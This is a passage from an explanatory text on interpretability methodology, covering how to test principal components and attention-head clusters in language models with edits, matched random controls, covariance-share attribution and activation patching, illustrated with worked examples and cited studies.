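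The broad split is harder to test. Giving "bird" only the animal–plant score of "flower" produces the scores (−0.55, 0.45, 0), which don't belong to any of the four concepts. If the model then predicts nonsense, this may be because it has never encountered such a state. Copying all three scores avoids this problem but no longer tests the broad split by itself. Researchers can compare the two edits. If copying the first score alone makes the model predict roots instead of legs, the broad split affects the prediction on its own.

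Removal has a similar drawback, because it places all four concepts halfway between animals and plants. It is most useful for testing whether the model depends on a component at all, while a swap tests whether changing the component has the predicted effect.

### Choosing fair comparisons

A large edit can disrupt a model regardless of what it removes, so its effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. In a 1,000-dimensional space, a random direction accounts for 0.1% of the variance on average. Removing a component that accounts for 10% is a much larger change, so it could disrupt the model more even if the component had no special role.

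A fairer comparison uses random directions with the same variance as the component. If the components $v_k$ have variances $\lambda_k$, a direction $u$ that matches component $j$ satisfies

$$u = \sum_k a_k v_k, \qquad \sum_k a_k^2 = 1, \qquad \sum_k a_k^2\lambda_k = \lambda_j$$

with $a_j = 0$, so that $u$ contains none of the component itself. Suppose the variances are 4, 3, 2 and 1. An equal mixture of the first and third components has a variance of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which matches the second.

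No direction varies more than the first component, so it has no such match unless another component has the same variance. The researcher can instead remove several other components whose variances add up to the same total, such as the second and fourth here. Some of these sets will include other meaningful components, so the researcher needs many comparisons to estimate the usual damage.

A swap should be compared with a change that moves the hidden state equally far in a random direction. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this control in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, where they added concept vectors to a model's hidden states. Each prompt contained ten tokens, and the model had to name the one whose hidden state they had altered, or answer "none". With digits as labels, Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B identified the right token in 48%, 72% and 84% of trials.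 With random vectors of the same length, they did so in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, so the size of the change can't explain their success.

Testing a cluster of heads requires comparing the effect of disabling it with the effect of disabling random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because heads in a cluster often come from similar depths, and disabling any heads at those depths might have a similar effect. If the cluster were no different from a random set, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that disabling it would do more damage than disabling any of 19 random sets.

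Zou and colleagues made this comparison after searching for heads that affect whether the model reports a change. For each set size, they drew ten random sets from the layers they had searched. The selected heads differed clearly from the random sets once the sets contained 32 heads. A search like this picks heads because of their effect, so the final test has to use new inputs. The team reserved concepts and tokens for this test and kept them out of the search.

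Disabling a head by setting its output to zero also removes the constant part of that output, which later layers may rely on. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs keeps the constant part. Activation patching instead inserts the output that the same head produced on a different run.

Tests of feature clusters also need random clusters for comparison. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that form a triangle or a similar shape, with a different kind of context at each corner. In one group, the corners seemed to stand for grammatical person. Levinson pushed the hidden states towards a corner, and another language model judged whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description.

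All eight groups that qualified for this test had positive scores, from 0.118 to 0.419, but only the grammatical-person group scored higher than all three groups of randomly chosen features. Those random groups had passed the same geometric screening and scored between 0.150 and 0.358, so a positive score alone doesn't show that the model uses a group's structure.

The edit also needs testing on new sentences, new members of each category and, ideally, categories not used to fit the components. The proxies of Friedman and colleagues show why new sentences from a familiar distribution may not be enough.

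Researchers also have to check for damage unrelated to the hierarchy. When Guan and colleagues removed BERT's diagonal heads, its question-answering accuracy collapsed. The collapse shows that the heads matter, but not what they contribute. If removing an animal–plant component harms arithmetic as much as questions about animals, the component probably has a broader role or the edit is too disruptive. Researchers can adjust the strength of the random edits until they harm unrelated tasks as much as removing the component does, then compare the effects on questions about animals.

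A tree of heads allows a more specific test, which is to disable heads in pairs. If heads on the same branch can replace each other, disabling one may have little effect, while disabling both reduces accuracy by much more than the sum of the two separate reductions. Suppose disabling two heads separately reduces accuracy by 1 and 2 percentage points, but disabling both reduces it by 15. The excess of 12 points suggests that each head can partly compensate for the other. If the tree predicts which heads compensate for each other, the excess should be larger for pairs on the same branch than for pairs the same number of layers apart on different branches.

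If an edit has no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores the structure, because other heads may compensate or another direction may contain the same information. A positive result can also be incomplete. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose what to test with PCA, regression or clustering, so causal experiments miss what those methods miss. A strong edit can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behaviour.

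### Tracing a component to individual heads

PCA finds directions in the hidden state but not the heads that produce them. The two are easy to connect because the hidden state is a running total. Let $o_j$ be what part $j$ (the embedding, a head or an MLP) adds to it, and $\bar o_j$ the mean of $o_j$ over the sample. The part's contribution to the score on component $v$ is

$$c_j = (o_j - \bar o_j)\cdot v, \qquad t = \sum_j c_j$$

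The variance of the score then splits into one covariance for each part:

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) = \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(c_j, t), \qquad s_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_j,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1$$

The share $s_j$ is positive if part $j$ usually pushes the score in the direction the score ends up taking, and negative if it usually pushes the other way. At the end of GPT-2 small, there are 157 shares: one for the embedding, 144 for the attention heads and 12 for the MLPs.

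Suppose four parts make these contributions to an animal–plant component:

| Part | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 25% |
| Head A | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 62.5% |
| Head B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −25% |
| MLP | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 37.5% |
| Total score | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 100% |

For head A, the products with the total score are 12, 8, 8 and 12, which add up to 40. The squares of the total score add up to 64, so head A's share is 40/64, or 62.5%. Comparing each part's own variance would be misleading, because head B varies as much as the embedding but reduces the distance between animals and plants, while the embedding increases it.

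In this example, head A's share of the variance is also its share of the distance between animals and plants. The two groups are 8 apart on the component, and head A contributes 5 of that, or 62.5%. Removing head A reduces the variance by more than this share. The scores become 1, 2, −2 and −1, and only 16% of the original variance remains.

Adding up the shares within each cluster of heads connects the dendrogram to the PCA plot. If one cluster supplies most of the animal–plant component and another supplies most of the bird–fish component, that is evidence that the clusters correspond to levels of the concept hierarchy, provided that random groups of heads from the same layers don't divide the components as clearly.

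The calculation is exact for models such as GPT-2, which add each output directly to the hidden state. BERT normalises the hidden state after each addition, so earlier contributions need rescaling. If the researcher scales all hidden states to the same length before PCA, they also have to scale each contribution by the same factor as its hidden state.

The shares describe only what each part adds directly. If the MLP in the example depends entirely on head A, disabling the head also removes the MLP's contribution. The remaining contributions from the embedding and head B cancel, so animals and plants end up in the same place, even though head A's share was only 62.5%. Researchers can separate the head's direct effect from its effect through later parts by disabling it once with those parts held fixed and once with them allowed to change.

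Even a head that produces most of a component may have no effect on the answer, because later layers may not use that component. Each head's share of a component is therefore best used to choose which heads to test.

### A study that combined PCA and patching

Zou and colleagues combined the two approaches in their experiment with altered tokens. They didn't compute covariance shares, and the ten token positions are a flat set of groups, but the same steps would work for nested categories.

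They began with PCA on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, colouring each point by the position of the altered token. The ten positions largely overlapped until layer 24 in Qwen, layer 17 in LLaMA and layer 29 in Gemma, where they suddenly formed ten separate clusters.

The team then patched each head in turn, replacing its output with its output from a run without an altered token. Patching most heads made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped most when the team patched one or two heads, which it calls router heads, in the layer where the clusters appeared. PCA on the outputs of all heads in that layer agreed with this result, as the router heads' outputs formed separate clusters for the ten positions while the other heads' outputs remained mixed.

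Patching showed that the router heads matter, but not what they do. To find out, the team altered one token and made the router heads attend just after a different one. Qwen then gave the other token's position in 63% of trials, LLaMA in 70% and Gemma in 36%. This is strong evidence about the heads' role because the team had predicted that specific wrong answer. In Gemma, 28% of answers still gave the altered token's position, so other parts of that model probably also carry it.

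A separate experiment tested how well a component's size predicts its importance within the 32 heads that affect whether the model reports any change. The team used SVD to split the part of each head's output that comes from changes in its value vectors into components. They ran the SVD separately for each trial, so these are not principal components of a sample. They then removed either the five largest components or all the others.

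| Model | Correct without removal | Correct without the leading five | Correct without the others | Leading five's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 5.1% | 44.6% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 13.5% | 81.2% | 81.5% |

The leading components matter most in all three models, unlike in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, where a feature with little variance was just as important. Yet the variance of the components doesn't predict the effect of removing them well. In LLaMA, the two sets of components have almost equal variance, but removing the leading five lowers performance by 11.9 percentage points, while removing the others lowers it by only 2.2.

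PCA coloured by position would probably have missed these 32 heads. They come from layers before the one where the positions separate, and they mainly affect whether the model reports a change at all. Replacing the outputs of such heads with those from an unaltered run raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in LLaMA and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The team found them by searching for heads that change the answer, whether or not their outputs formed visible clusters.
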